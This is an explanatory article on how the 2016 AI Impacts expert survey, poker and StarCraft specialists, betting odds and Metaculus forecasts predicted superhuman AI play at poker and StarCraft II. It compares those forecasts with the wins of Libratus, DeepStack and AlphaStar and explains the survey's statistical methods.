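# How expert forecasts of superhuman poker and StarCraft play fared

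## What were the two games, and how well did AI play them in mid-2016?

In May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered a survey about the future of their field. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of the research group AI Impacts ran it with three colleagues. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, that the survey covered, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Two of them were winning the World Series of Poker and beating the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. Programs have since beaten professionals at forms of both games, so the forecasts can be checked against events. The result depends on the rules of the games and on what a forecast with a date means.

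### Poker and the World Series

In Texas hold'em, the most popular kind of poker, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand and the chips already in it), call (match the bet) or raise. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start every hand, and players measure their results in big blinds.

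Heads-up poker is poker between two players. Computer scientists favour it because one player's gain is the other's loss, and such a game has a strategy, known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium, that at least breaks even on average against any opponent, provided the two take turns as dealer. With three or more players, this guarantee disappears because two of them can hurt the third without agreeing to.

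Betting rules affect the size of the game even more. In limit poker every bet has a fixed size, while in no-limit poker a player may bet any number of chips, up to their whole stack. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that heads-up limit hold'em has just under 10^14 decision points (situations in which a player has to act) and heads-up no-limit has more than 10^160.

Poker can be played as a cash game or a tournament. In a cash game, chips stand for money, and players can leave or buy more chips when they like. In a tournament, all players pay the same entry fee for the same number of chips, and the blinds rise over time. Players who run out of chips are out, and prizes depend on finishing order. A tournament player close to a prize may therefore be right to decline a gamble that would be profitable in a cash game.

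The World Series of Poker is an annual series of tournaments in Las Vegas. In 2017 it had 74 events that awarded the winner a bracelet. The most famous is the Main Event, a no-limit hold'em tournament with a $10,000 entry fee. "Winning the World Series" might therefore mean winning any bracelet event, though most people would think of the Main Event. The official rules (World Series of Poker, 2017) allowed only people aged 21 or over, with proof of age, to enter, so a program could not enter in its own name.

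### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a computer war game published by Blizzard Entertainment. In its main competitive form, two players mine resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. In *StarCraft II*, a joint paper by Blizzard and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe what makes the game difficult for a program. Players don't take turns. The game advances at least 16 times a second, and both players can act at any time. Each has about 10^8 possible actions at any moment, because an order can target any point on the screen. The consequences of early choices, such as which units to build, may not appear until the armies meet much later. A "fog of war" also hides the parts of the map where a player has no units. Speed matters too. Most people perform between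 30 and 300 actions a minute, and professionals often briefly exceed 500.

### Hidden information

Poker and StarCraft II are imperfect-information games, in which each side can't see everything that matters, whereas chess and Go players see the whole board. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses Kuhn poker, a toy version of the game, to illustrate the difficulty this causes. Two players each put in one chip, take one card from a pack of three (a jack, a queen and a king), and may bet one more chip.

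Suppose the player with the queen passes and the opponent bets. The opponent has either the jack, which loses to the queen, or the king, which beats it. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so if p is the probability of a jack, calling wins 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 chips on average. Calling is therefore better than folding when p is above 1/4. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three, a quarter of the bets come from a jack, and the queen's holder does equally well by calling or folding. The queen's holder should call if the opponent bluffs more often than that and fold if the opponent bluffs less often. But the opponent's best rate of bluffing depends on how often the queen's holder calls.

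A chess program can take a position, look some moves ahead and score the positions it finds there, regardless of how the players reached the starting position. This doesn't work for a poker player holding the queen, because her prospects depend on which cards her opponent would bet with, which depends in turn on how the opponent expects her to play, and that reasoning is circular. Moravčík and colleagues give this as the reason why look-ahead search, the main method in programs for perfect-information games, could not be applied directly to poker.

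Size is not the explanation. Go has about 10^170 decision points by their count, so heads-up no-limit hold'em is no bigger. Heads-up limit hold'em is actually smaller than checkers, and yet, as Bowling and colleagues point out, a program first won a game against the checkers world champion 17 years before one won a meaningful match against poker professionals. Researchers solved checkers in 2007 and limit hold'em eight years later. (StarCraft has both problems at once: *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, gives an estimate of 10^1685 possible states.)

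In StarCraft II, the hidden information is the enemy's army. An opponent may be spending everything on a quick attack or building up an economy to win later. Early defences save the game against a quick attack but otherwise waste money. So players send a unit to scout, and their opponents keep the scout away or fake a strategy. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) lists these tricks among the game's complications.

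For example, in the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015), an annual contest between programs that play the older StarCraft: Brood War, an entrant called ZZZKBot launched the same all-out early attack in every game and won 88% of them. It then played Djem5, a strong Russian player, who sent a worker into its base, saw the attack coming, put up cannons and won easily. The next game went the same way.

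### The state of play in mid-2016

The survey opened on 3 May 2016, seven weeks after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) called Lee the best player of the last decade. Both players in Go can see the whole board, so the win was only indirect evidence about poker or StarCraft, but the respondents answered with it fresh in mind.

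By mid-2016, researchers had more or less finished with the simplest competitive version of poker, heads-up limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues had announced in January 2015 that the game was "essentially weakly solved". This meant that an opponent who made no mistakes and exploited every weakness in the program's strategy could play 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and the results would still not show with 95% confidence that the strategy fell short of a perfect one.

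In no-limit, however, humans still came out ahead. In April and May 2015, four leading heads-up specialists played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and finished 732,713 chips ahead. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), one of the program's three makers, works this out as 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands and calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans. The university's own announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called it a "statistical tie". Both describe the same lead, which was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. "Tie" is generous, because although luck remained a possible explanation, the best estimate was still that the humans were clearly better.

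The weakness came partly from Claudico's method. Its makers had computed a strategy for a smaller version of no-limit hold'em that allowed only certain bet sizes. When a human bet an amount in between, the software substituted a nearby size from its list. In one hand it treated a raise as a call, then used the wrong pot size and folded a strong hand after committing about three quarters of its chips.

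The match also shows how much luck affects poker. The organisers dealt the same cards twice with the seats reversed to cancel out some of the luck, yet the result after 80,000 hands still wasn't statistically significant. A player in a tournament sees a small fraction of that number, so a single win or loss at the World Series would be very weak evidence of how good a program is. Claudico's match was also very different from the Main Event, because it had two players at a time and the stacks went back to 200 big blinds before every hand, so nobody could build up a lead or run out of chips.

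Still, two earlier programs had lost to professionals and then won a year later. Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov at chess in 1996 and beat him in 1997, and Polaris lost to professionals at limit hold'em in 2007 and won in 2008. Two famous cases are a small sample, but anyone forecasting poker in 2016 could have known about them.

StarCraft programs were much further behind. The ones that researchers entered in contests played Brood War rather than StarCraft II, using an interface that enthusiasts had made by reverse engineering. Blizzard had told the AIIDE organisers that it did not want a similar one for StarCraft II, and the official interface came out only in August 2017. At Brood War, Djem5 beat three of the top four programs of 2015, winning all seven games. The organisers admitted that short matches were a little unfair to programs written for tournaments of thousands of games, and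 they noted that some programs had beaten ranked amateurs, but they concluded that the programs were "still a long way from beating the professionals". Farooq, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *StarCraft AI Competition*, came to much the same view after a test at another contest. Oh, a former StarCraft II professional, easily beat the leading entrants. The second-placed program kept to its original plan even after he had scouted the buildings that gave it away.

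### What a forecast with a date claims

A researcher who says that AI will beat the best StarCraft II players "in six years" could mean the earliest plausible date, a best guess or a date by which they are nearly sure it will have happened. To avoid this ambiguity, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked others how likely success was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either set of answers gives three points on a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve never falls, but three points don't determine its shape, so estimating the probability for a year between them requires an assumption about the rest of the curve.

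A hypothetical forecaster in 2016 gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2018, 50% by 2022 and 90% by 2031. The event happens in 2024, two years after the 50% date. That does not make the forecast wrong, because the forecaster thought the event was as likely to happen after 2022 as before. If the probabilities are sound, half of such events will happen after their 50% dates, one in ten before their 10% dates and one in ten after their 90% dates. An event in 2017 or 2035 would be stronger evidence against the forecaster, though one event in five should fall outside the range between the 10% and 90% dates.

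Luck can strongly affect a forecaster's record on only two games. If the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both fall on the same side of the 50% date half of the time. The chance that at least one would fall outside the range from 10% to 90% is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The outcomes are probably not independent, because some of the same advances in machine learning help with both games, and this makes two misses on the same side even more likely.

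Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to resolve it by judging whether the event has happened and when. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) describes a milestone in game-playing AI as one specific problem, in a specific environment, under specified constraints. It cites the different interfaces that people and programs use as one reason to doubt that matches between them are fair. The judgment can change if poker is played at a full table instead of between two players, or if a StarCraft program gets a picture of the screen instead of data straight from the game. The 2016 survey also asked when each task would be feasible for a well-funded laboratory that chose to attempt it. A task may be feasible for years before anyone attempts it, so a public win that meets the conditions shows only that the task had become feasible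 by that date.

A forecast is "too late" if AI reached the milestone before the forecast date, which means the forecasters underestimated progress. It is "too early" if AI reached the milestone after that date, or if the date has passed and AI has still not reached it, which means they overestimated progress. The forecast date is the 50% date unless the text names another. For the invented forecaster above, a win in 2019 would make the forecast three years too late, and the win in 2024 makes it two years too early.

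## What dates did the 2016 survey give?

The 2016 survey team contacted researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, or 21%. Poker and StarCraft were a small part of the survey, which mostly concerned AI that could do every task or every job, and its consequences. They were among 32 narrow milestones in the fifth of seven parts, and each respondent saw four of these at random. If all respondents had completed that part, each milestone would have received 44 answers on average. Poker received 37 and StarCraft 24, the fewest of any milestone.

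Respondents answered quickly. On the welcome page of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), copied in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the organisers gave a median completion time of 12 minutes for the whole survey and asked people for their "current best guesses". The organisers sent $250 to every tenth person who finished, whatever they had answered, so respondents had no financial incentive to look up the latest poker results first.

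### The wording of the two questions

The full description of the poker milestone was "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." Respondents had to decide which event this meant and how much the winner could rely on luck. The StarCraft milestone required a program to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen", and its description ended with a short list of the game's difficulties.

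To meet the StarCraft milestone, a program has to beat the best players "at least 50% of the time", so one famous victory would not be enough. It also has to work from the video a human player sees. Anyone who reads only the paper can easily miss the video condition, since the table of milestones cuts the description off after "at least 50". This probably happened because LaTeX, the typesetting software many scientists use, ignores the rest of a line after a percent sign. The questionnaire itself had the full sentence.

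Respondents were forecasting when a task would become feasible, not when a public match would take place. The survey counted a task as feasible once a top-funded lab that decided to do it would need less than a year, and respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would decide to. If StarCraft became feasible on 31 May 2022, a lab that started work that day would have its program before 31 May 2023. A person's date for feasibility should therefore come before their date for a public demonstration, by up to a year if a lab starts at once and by more if none does. Likewise, if a leading lab announces a win after ten months of work, the task was already feasible when the work began.

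This makes the forecasts hard to check, since nobody can observe the day a task becomes feasible. For this reason, a follow-up survey from 2019 asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public" (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

### The answers

Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach each of three set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing), and others estimated the chance within each of three set periods (the fixed-years framing). For poker, 20 people answered in the first framing and 17 in the second. For StarCraft, 12 people answered in each. The table gives the median answers that AI Impacts published, with calendar dates counted from 31 May 2016, the midpoint of the survey.

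| Question | Poker | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1 (May 2017) | 2 (May 2018) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 3 (May 2019) | 5 (May 2021) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 5.5 (November 2021) | 10 (May 2026) |
| Chance within 10 years (by May 2026) | 70% | 70% |
| Chance within 20 years (by May 2036) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance within 50 years (by May 2066) | 99% | 99% |

The last three StarCraft figures are somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues, who had the same data, give medians of 55%, 85% and 97%, although their poker figures match those in the table. Neither source explains the difference, but one team may have counted a respondent whom the other left out. With 12 answers, the median is halfway between the sixth and seventh, so one extra answer can change it. For example, if the sixth answer for 10 years was 40% and the seventh was 70%, the median would be 55%,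 and adding a respondent who answered 70% or higher would raise it to 70%.

Respondents also disagreed more than the medians show. In the fixed-probabilities group for poker, the middle half of the answers for an even chance ran from 2 to 5 years, or mid-2018 to mid-2021. At least one person answered zero years even for a 90% chance, and so believed that a good lab could already have done it. Someone in the fixed-years group gave AI no chance of reaching this standard within 20 years. For StarCraft, the middle half of the answers for an even chance ran from 4 to 8.5 years. One respondent answered 60 years, which helped raise the mean to 10.8, more than twice the median.

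### Two framings, two forecasts

The answers under the two framings differ more than they should, given that both framings ask about the same thing and respondents were assigned to them at random. For StarCraft, the median answer was a 90% chance within 10 years under fixed probabilities and 70% under fixed years (or 55%, according to Zhang and colleagues). For poker, the median respondent under fixed probabilities thought success 90% likely by November 2021, while the median respondent under fixed years thought it only 70% likely by May 2026.

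The groups are small, but the gap is unlikely to be a fluke of these two games. Grace and colleagues found that framing affected the answers to all their prediction questions, and they saw the same in their pilot studies. AI Impacts notes that asking for the chance within a fixed number of years consistently leads to later forecasts. For example, people asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years put it at only 30%.

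Comparing the poker forecasts directly requires estimating a 50% date from the fixed-years answers, which depends on how the chance of success is assumed to grow over time. The arithmetic here is an illustration and does not come from the survey. The simplest assumption is a constant rate r, under which a task that is still not feasible at the start of a year always has the same chance of becoming feasible during it. The chance of success within t years is then 1 − e^(−rt).

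- To get 70% at 10 years, e^(−10r) must equal 0.3, so r = ln(1/0.3)/10, or about 0.12 a year.
- At 20 years the same curve gives 1 − 0.3² = 91%, very close to the median answer of 90%.
- The curve reaches 50% at ln 2/r, which is about 5.8 years, or March 2022.

With fixed probabilities, the 50% date for poker was 3 years away, so the change of framing nearly doubles the wait, to 5.8 years. AI Impacts' figures also give 5.8 years for StarCraft, because the fixed-years medians are the same for both games. The lower medians in Zhang and colleagues' table don't fit a constant rate as well. A constant-rate curve through 55% at 10 years reaches 50% after 8.7 years (February 2025), and one through 85% at 20 years reaches it after 7.3 years (September 2023).

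The 5.8 years is a rough estimate. The earliest date in the fixed-years question was 2026, and the median chance by then was already 70%, so the 50% point falls in a period the question didn't cover. A straight line from zero to 70% would put it at 7.1 years, in July 2023. A question that starts at ten years is imprecise for events that people expect within a few years. Someone certain that AI would master poker in 2018 could only have entered 100% three times, as could someone certain it would happen in 2025.

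The earlier dates aren't necessarily right. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both.

### From many answers to one date

To average answers of two different kinds, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a complete curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape, k, determines how the chance builds up. With k = 1 the curve is the constant-rate curve from above, with r = 1/θ. With a larger k it is S-shaped: the chance stays low at first, then climbs, then levels off towards 100%. In symbols, the chance of success within t years is

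F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve end at 100%. As an example, k = 3 and θ = 1.1 give a 10% chance at 1.2 years, 50% at 2.9 and 90% at 5.9, which is close to the median poker answers of 1, 3 and 5.5.

The procedure had three steps:

1. For each respondent, find the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers, by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible.
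2. For each future year, take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities, from both framings. This gives one average curve.
3. Read off the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The result was 3.6 years for poker, or early January 2020, and 6 years for StarCraft, or the end of May 2022. The paper's table labels these numbers "median", so they are easy to confuse with the median answers above. They are the points where the average curve reaches 50%, and may not match any respondent's answer.

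Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 answers. They kept the first step, then took the median k and the median θ across respondents and used these two values to draw a single gamma curve for each game. The curve reaches 50% in mid-2021 for poker, more than a year after the date from the average curve, and in about April 2023 for StarCraft. They also ran the original method on the data and got early 2020 and mid-2022, so the difference comes from the method.

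A made-up example with two forecasters shows how this can happen. Both have constant-rate curves. Ann's reaches 50% after 2 years and Ben's after 10. The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 4.1 years, because Ann's curve climbs so fast early on that it drags the average up with it. Now take medians of the parameters instead. Both shapes are 1, and the median scale is halfway between Ann's and Ben's, which gives a curve that reaches 50% after 6 years. Ann and Ben have not changed their minds about anything. (With other sets of forecasters the order can be reversed, so medians of parameters don't always give later dates.)

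The choice affects the width of the forecast even more. An average curve reflects disagreement between people as well as each person's uncertainty. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, the average curve for poker takes about 7 years to climb from 25% to 75%, from late 2017 to the start of 2025. The curve with median parameters takes about 4 years, from mid-2019 to late 2023. For StarCraft, the average curve takes nearly 15 years and the curve with median parameters takes about 7.

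Zhang and colleagues had planned to use the average curve for their own survey but switched to the medians of the parameters. They cite evidence that medians produce more accurate forecasts, and they point out that the method is simpler to compute and less sensitive to extreme answers. That lower sensitivity matters when one of 12 respondents answers 60 years. However, the median k and the median θ may come from different people, so the final curve can combine one person's shape with another's scale and match nobody's view. Neither method can represent someone who thinks the event may never happen, because a gamma curve always ends at 100%. Zhang and colleagues mention this limitation for their own method.

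The table collects the 50% dates.

| Method | Poker | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer, fixed probabilities | May 2019 | May 2021 |
| Average of all curves, both framings (Grace and colleagues) | January 2020 | May 2022 |
| Curve with median parameters, both framings (Zhang and colleagues) | mid-2021 | April 2023 |
| Constant-rate curve through the median chance at 10 years, fixed years | March 2022 | March 2022 or February 2025, depending on the source of the median |

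The experts' forecast for poker therefore ranges from mid-2019 to early 2022, depending on how the experts were asked and how their answers are combined. That range spans almost three years, while the earliest date was only three years away at the time of the survey. January 2020 has the best claim to be the survey's official answer, because the survey team published it and it uses everybody's replies. But an event in late 2020 would come later than one version of the forecast predicted and earlier than another, even though both versions are based on the same 37 people.

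### Who answered

The fixed-probabilities median for poker comes from only 20 of the 37 people surveyed. A standard 95% confidence interval for the median of 20 answers runs from the sixth smallest to the sixth largest. Here that range is about 2 to 5 years, so even if the sample was random, the median of all the authors could have been anywhere from mid-2018 to mid-2021. For StarCraft, with 12 answers, the same calculation gives a range at least as wide as 4 to 8.5 years. Sampling error is about as large as the differences between methods.

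The sample may not have been random, because four in five authors did not reply. Grace and colleagues left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views about AI's future would not be more likely to take part, but the welcome page named it, and people could still leave at that point. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied. On average, the respondents had fewer citations (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues describe these differences as small. The 40% gap in citations seems larger than that, though a few highly cited researchers can heavily influence such averages.

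Their better argument is that citations and seniority did not predict when a respondent expected machines to outperform humans at everything, so a shortage of senior people should not have shifted those dates much. Whether the same holds for poker and StarCraft is unknown, because the paper has no such test for the milestones. But on the general question, the combined forecast was 30 years for respondents who had gone to university in Asia and 74 years for those who had gone in North America. If forecasts for games differed in a similar way, the median for StarCraft could depend on which dozen people happened to be asked.

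The respondents were experts in machine learning but not necessarily in either game, a weakness that a larger sample would not have fixed. Tasks were assigned at random, so a specialist in image recognition might be asked about poker, laundry folding, pop songs and theorem proving. The questionnaire had questions about people's research area and how much they had thought about human-level AI, but none about whether they knew anything about poker or StarCraft programs. Some must have known of the 2015 match in which professionals beat Claudico, and a few may have worked on such programs. Most had no professional reason to follow either field closely. Their answers are best read as quick guesses by people who understood the methods well but may have known little about the games.

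## What did game specialists, professional players, bettors and forecasting sites predict?

People who knew poker or StarCraft much better than the average survey respondent also made predictions, mostly to journalists and mostly just before a match. Their predictions are harder to score than the survey's answers because few gave a date or a probability, and they did not all answer the same question. The poker predictions were also about heads-up matches, a different test from the World Series.

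### Poker researchers and professionals

In July 2007 two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, narrowly beat Polaris, the University of Alberta's program for heads-up limit hold'em. Neither expected humans to stay ahead for long. In *Stage set for a rematch as Polaris falls to poker professionals* (2007), Eslami said he thought the program was good enough to beat any of the best players in the world. Laak said he would bet on it against any human, according to the University of Alberta's account of the match. Polaris beat professionals in a match the next year.

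Another of Laak's predictions was less accurate. He thought the Alberta group had solved only about 10% of heads-up limit and would solve the rest in the next few years. The group announced its solution in January 2015, seven and a half years later, so at least one professional expected the machines to improve faster than they did.

No-limit had its first big match in April 2015, when Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico played four professionals. *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Walters and Watts, 2015) quotes two forecasts made before play began. Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, called the match "a 50-50 proposition". Doug Polk, whom many regarded as the best heads-up no-limit player in the world, imagined that the humans had an edge but found the outcome hard to call because he didn't know what he would be facing. The players may have been more confident in private.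 Halfway through the match, Carnegie Mellon University wrote that they had been sure they would crush the program. The professionals finished ahead, so Polk was right. Sandholm's even odds favoured neither side, and one match is little evidence of whether they were fair.

The same players assumed they would lose in the end. Polk told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2015) that computers would eventually beat humans, and that he hoped to make them "go a few more rounds" first, as Kasparov had at chess. Jason Les, another of the four, said "We know they'll eventually crush us" in the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015), and Bjorn Li told Carnegie Mellon University much the same. The players were right, but none of them gave a date, so a human win in 2017 or even 2027 would not have contradicted them.

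The same Los Angeles Times article, published on 21 May 2015, contains the only forecast by a specialist that gave a timeframe. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, estimated that mastering no-limit was one to three years away, or between May 2016 and May 2018. His group's next program, DeepStack, beat professionals in December 2016, according to *Skill Trumps Luck* (2017), an announcement by the Alberta AI institute Amii. Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, beat four leading heads-up specialists in January 2017. These wins came 19 and 20 months after Bowling's forecast, so whichever one counts as mastering the game, it fell within his range.

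Bowling had an unusual advantage, since he could help make his forecast come true. He knew what his own group was planning and roughly how good its methods were. Other experts could not easily have matched his forecast by thinking harder, though his advantage doesn't make it less accurate.

### The odds on the January 2017 match

Libratus played 120,000 hands against Les and three other professionals from 11 to 30 January 2017. According to Sandholm in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017), international betting sites made Libratus a clear underdog, with odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against it.

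At odds of 4-to-1 against, a $1 bet on Libratus makes $4 if it wins and loses $1 if it doesn't, so the bet breaks even on average if Libratus has a 1 in 5 (20%) chance of winning. At 5-to-1, the break-even chance is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Bettors as a group therefore seem to have given Libratus a 17% to 20% chance of winning.

The true figure was probably a little lower, because bookmakers offer slightly worse odds than they believe to be fair. Suppose that a site offered 4-to-1 against Libratus and 1-to-6 on the humans, so that a $6 bet on them would make $1. The two break-even probabilities are 20% and 86%, which add up to 106%. Dividing each by the total brings the chance for Libratus down to 19%. (The odds on the humans are invented, but the adjustment is standard.)

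A bigger problem is that the odds are second-hand. Darrow's *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (2017) gives the same numbers, but it quotes Sandholm in the next sentence, and the poker magazine Card Player credits him for them. He is probably the only source, and his program was the underdog. There's no particular reason to doubt him, but neither Spice's report nor the local coverage of the match says which sites he had looked at or how much money people had staked. A few small bets by fans of the players could produce odds like these. Les, who might have had a better idea of the humans' chances than most bettors, told Card Player that he had no side bets on the match.

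Polk, who was not playing this time, watched the first hands online and agreed with the bettors. He told Aupperlee (2017), in *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*, that Libratus used many of the same strategies as Claudico. He said it would have to be much better than Claudico to beat the humans, and he thought an improvement that large was "just not that likely". He was clearly wrong. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Claudico had lost by 9 big blinds per 100 hands, and Libratus won by nearly 15.

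Polk's argument was reasonable because the last match was the best evidence about the next one, but he also had reasons to expect a big improvement. Motherboard reported on the day play began that Libratus had used 15 million core hours of computation (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour), against three million for Claudico. It also reported that the Alberta group had just published a paper in which it claimed that DeepStack had beaten professionals at the same game. Reviewers had not yet checked the paper, and DeepStack's opponents were not the four specialists in Pittsburgh. Still, the Alberta group had solved limit hold'em, so its claim should have made people less sure that humans would keep winning at no-limit.

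Not every professional made a forecast. Les said he didn't know what to expect and compared Libratus to someone who had practised for years in Antarctica. Spice and Allen (2017) reported in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* that another of the four, Jimmy Chou, admitted after nine days of play that he and his colleagues had underestimated the program at first. Libratus was far ahead by then, so his remark is a recollection rather than a forecast, but it suggests that Polk wasn't the only one to underestimate the program.

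Sandholm later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm* that he had thought Libratus had about a 50–50 chance, and that the betting sites still put it at 50–50 after it had won the first three days. He took this as a sign that people have too much confidence in other people. His 50% estimate is less useful than the one from 2015 because he gave it after he knew the result.

The change in the odds also looks about right for the evidence. Card Player reported that after the second day Libratus was 150,000 chips ahead over nearly 9,000 hands, which is about 17 big blinds per 100 hands. The 2015 match shows roughly how much of this could be luck. A lead of 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of about 5. Over 9,000 hands the standard error would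 be about three times as large, or 15.

Libratus might really have been 10 big blinds per 100 hands better than the humans, or 10 worse. If luck follows a bell curve, a lead of 17 is about 4.5 times as likely in the first case (e^(2 × 10 × 17/15²)). Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should then have moved to 4.5 to 4, or 53%, and someone who started at 17% should have moved to 47%. These numbers depend on the assumed size of the gap, but moving to 50–50 was not obviously too small a shift.

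If bettors were overconfident in humans, the mistake was in the opening odds. One match can't show that they were, because an outsider with fair odds of 4 to 1 wins one time in five. But the victory was 2.5 to 3 times as likely if the true chance was 50% as it was if the chance was 17% to 20%, so it is mild evidence for Sandholm's view over the market's.

### StarCraft

Fewer forecasts are on record for StarCraft than for poker, and many of them were made shortly before the result. The closest thing to a group forecast outside the expert surveys comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts into a community prediction. On its question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, 258 people predicted when an AI would impressively defeat a professional at StarCraft II. Their last combined forecast gave a 25% chance by 29 January 2019, 50% by 8 August 2019 and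 75% by 29 July 2020.

The question resolved on 24 January 2019, the day Fortune (2019) reported the victories of DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar. The forecast was therefore about six and a half months too late. This is a small miss, because the date fell just outside the range between the 25% and 75% dates, and half of all events should fall outside that range.

AlphaStar won its matches against two professionals on 12 and 19 December 2018, but DeepMind kept them secret. For five weeks, members of the site were giving probabilities for something that had already happened. A few dozen people at DeepMind could have beaten the community prediction because they already knew the results.

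Oriol Vinyals, one of the people who knew most about AlphaStar, sounded cautious until shortly before its first win over a professional. He was a DeepMind researcher and first author of the 2017 paper on StarCraft II, and AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* traces his public comments. In March 2018 he said he didn't know whether the program would be able to beat the best human players. When someone at a Blizzard convention on 3 November 2018 asked whether it could play that day, he answered that it was "still a bit early in the research". The first win over a professional came 39 days later.

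Vinyals was asked about that day and gave no date for a later match, so his answer should not count as a failed forecast. He may also have preferred not to promise anything before his team had tested the program. But an outsider who took his answer as a guide to the near future would have been badly misled, even though Vinyals had access to all the results.

A second question on the site, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019), set a higher bar. A member posted it in November 2019, asking for a date before the end of November 2023. The question attracted 154 forecasters and resolved as not having happened by then. The two questions may differ only slightly in the skill they required, since MaNa, the stronger of AlphaStar's two opponents in December 2018, seems to have finished 13th in that year's world championship (AI Impacts, 2020).

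The community's last forecast, that no such win would come before the deadline, was correct. It deserves little credit, because forecasters could change their answers until the deadline. The question also required an actual win, so a "no" could mean that AI was not good enough or that nobody arranged the match. The 2016 survey asked about feasibility to try to avoid this ambiguity.

Another survey might have added a proper expert forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) questioned people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, about half a year before the AlphaStar announcement. They included four calibration questions, which used near-term events to test how good each person was at forecasting. Two concerned self-driving cars and one concerned the quality of DeepMind's milestones. For the fourth, depending on the conference, people gave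 the chance either that a program from OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2 or that fake videos would affect the coming American elections.

None of the four questions, as the paper describes them, mentions StarCraft. The DeepMind question may have made some people think of it, but the paper doesn't give its exact wording, or the answers to any of the four. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the questions only to identify people who had answered 0% or 100% to at least one, on the grounds that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. They found 41 among the 157 experts. That is a warning about how experts use probabilities, but it can't be compared with what happened in poker or StarCraft.

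### Did people closer to the games do better?

The table lists the predictions that have a known source, a date and an event to test them against. It leaves out recollections and statements that something would happen "eventually".

| Who | When | Prediction | Probability or date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eslami, professional | July 2007 | Polaris can beat any of the best players at heads-up limit | None given | Polaris beat professionals in 2008 |
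| Laak, professional | July 2007 | Researchers will finish solving heads-up limit | "Next few years" | Solved in January 2015: too early |
| Sandholm, Claudico's lead developer | April 2015 | Claudico beats four professionals | 50% | The professionals finished ahead |
| Polk, professional | April 2015 | Humans have an edge over Claudico | Above 50% | The professionals finished ahead: right |
| Bowling, head of the Alberta group | May 2015 | AI masters no-limit | May 2016 to May 2018 | December 2016 or January 2017: right |
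| Betting sites, according to Sandholm | January 2017 | Libratus beats four professionals | 17% to 20% | Libratus won |
| Polk, professional | January 2017 | Humans beat Libratus | AI win "not that likely" | Libratus won: wrong |
| Metaculus members | Last forecast before 24 January 2019 | AI impressively defeats a StarCraft II professional | 50% by 8 August 2019 | 24 January 2019: too late |
| Metaculus members | Last forecast, November 2023 | AI beats a top-ten StarCraft II player | After 30 November 2023 | Not by then: right |

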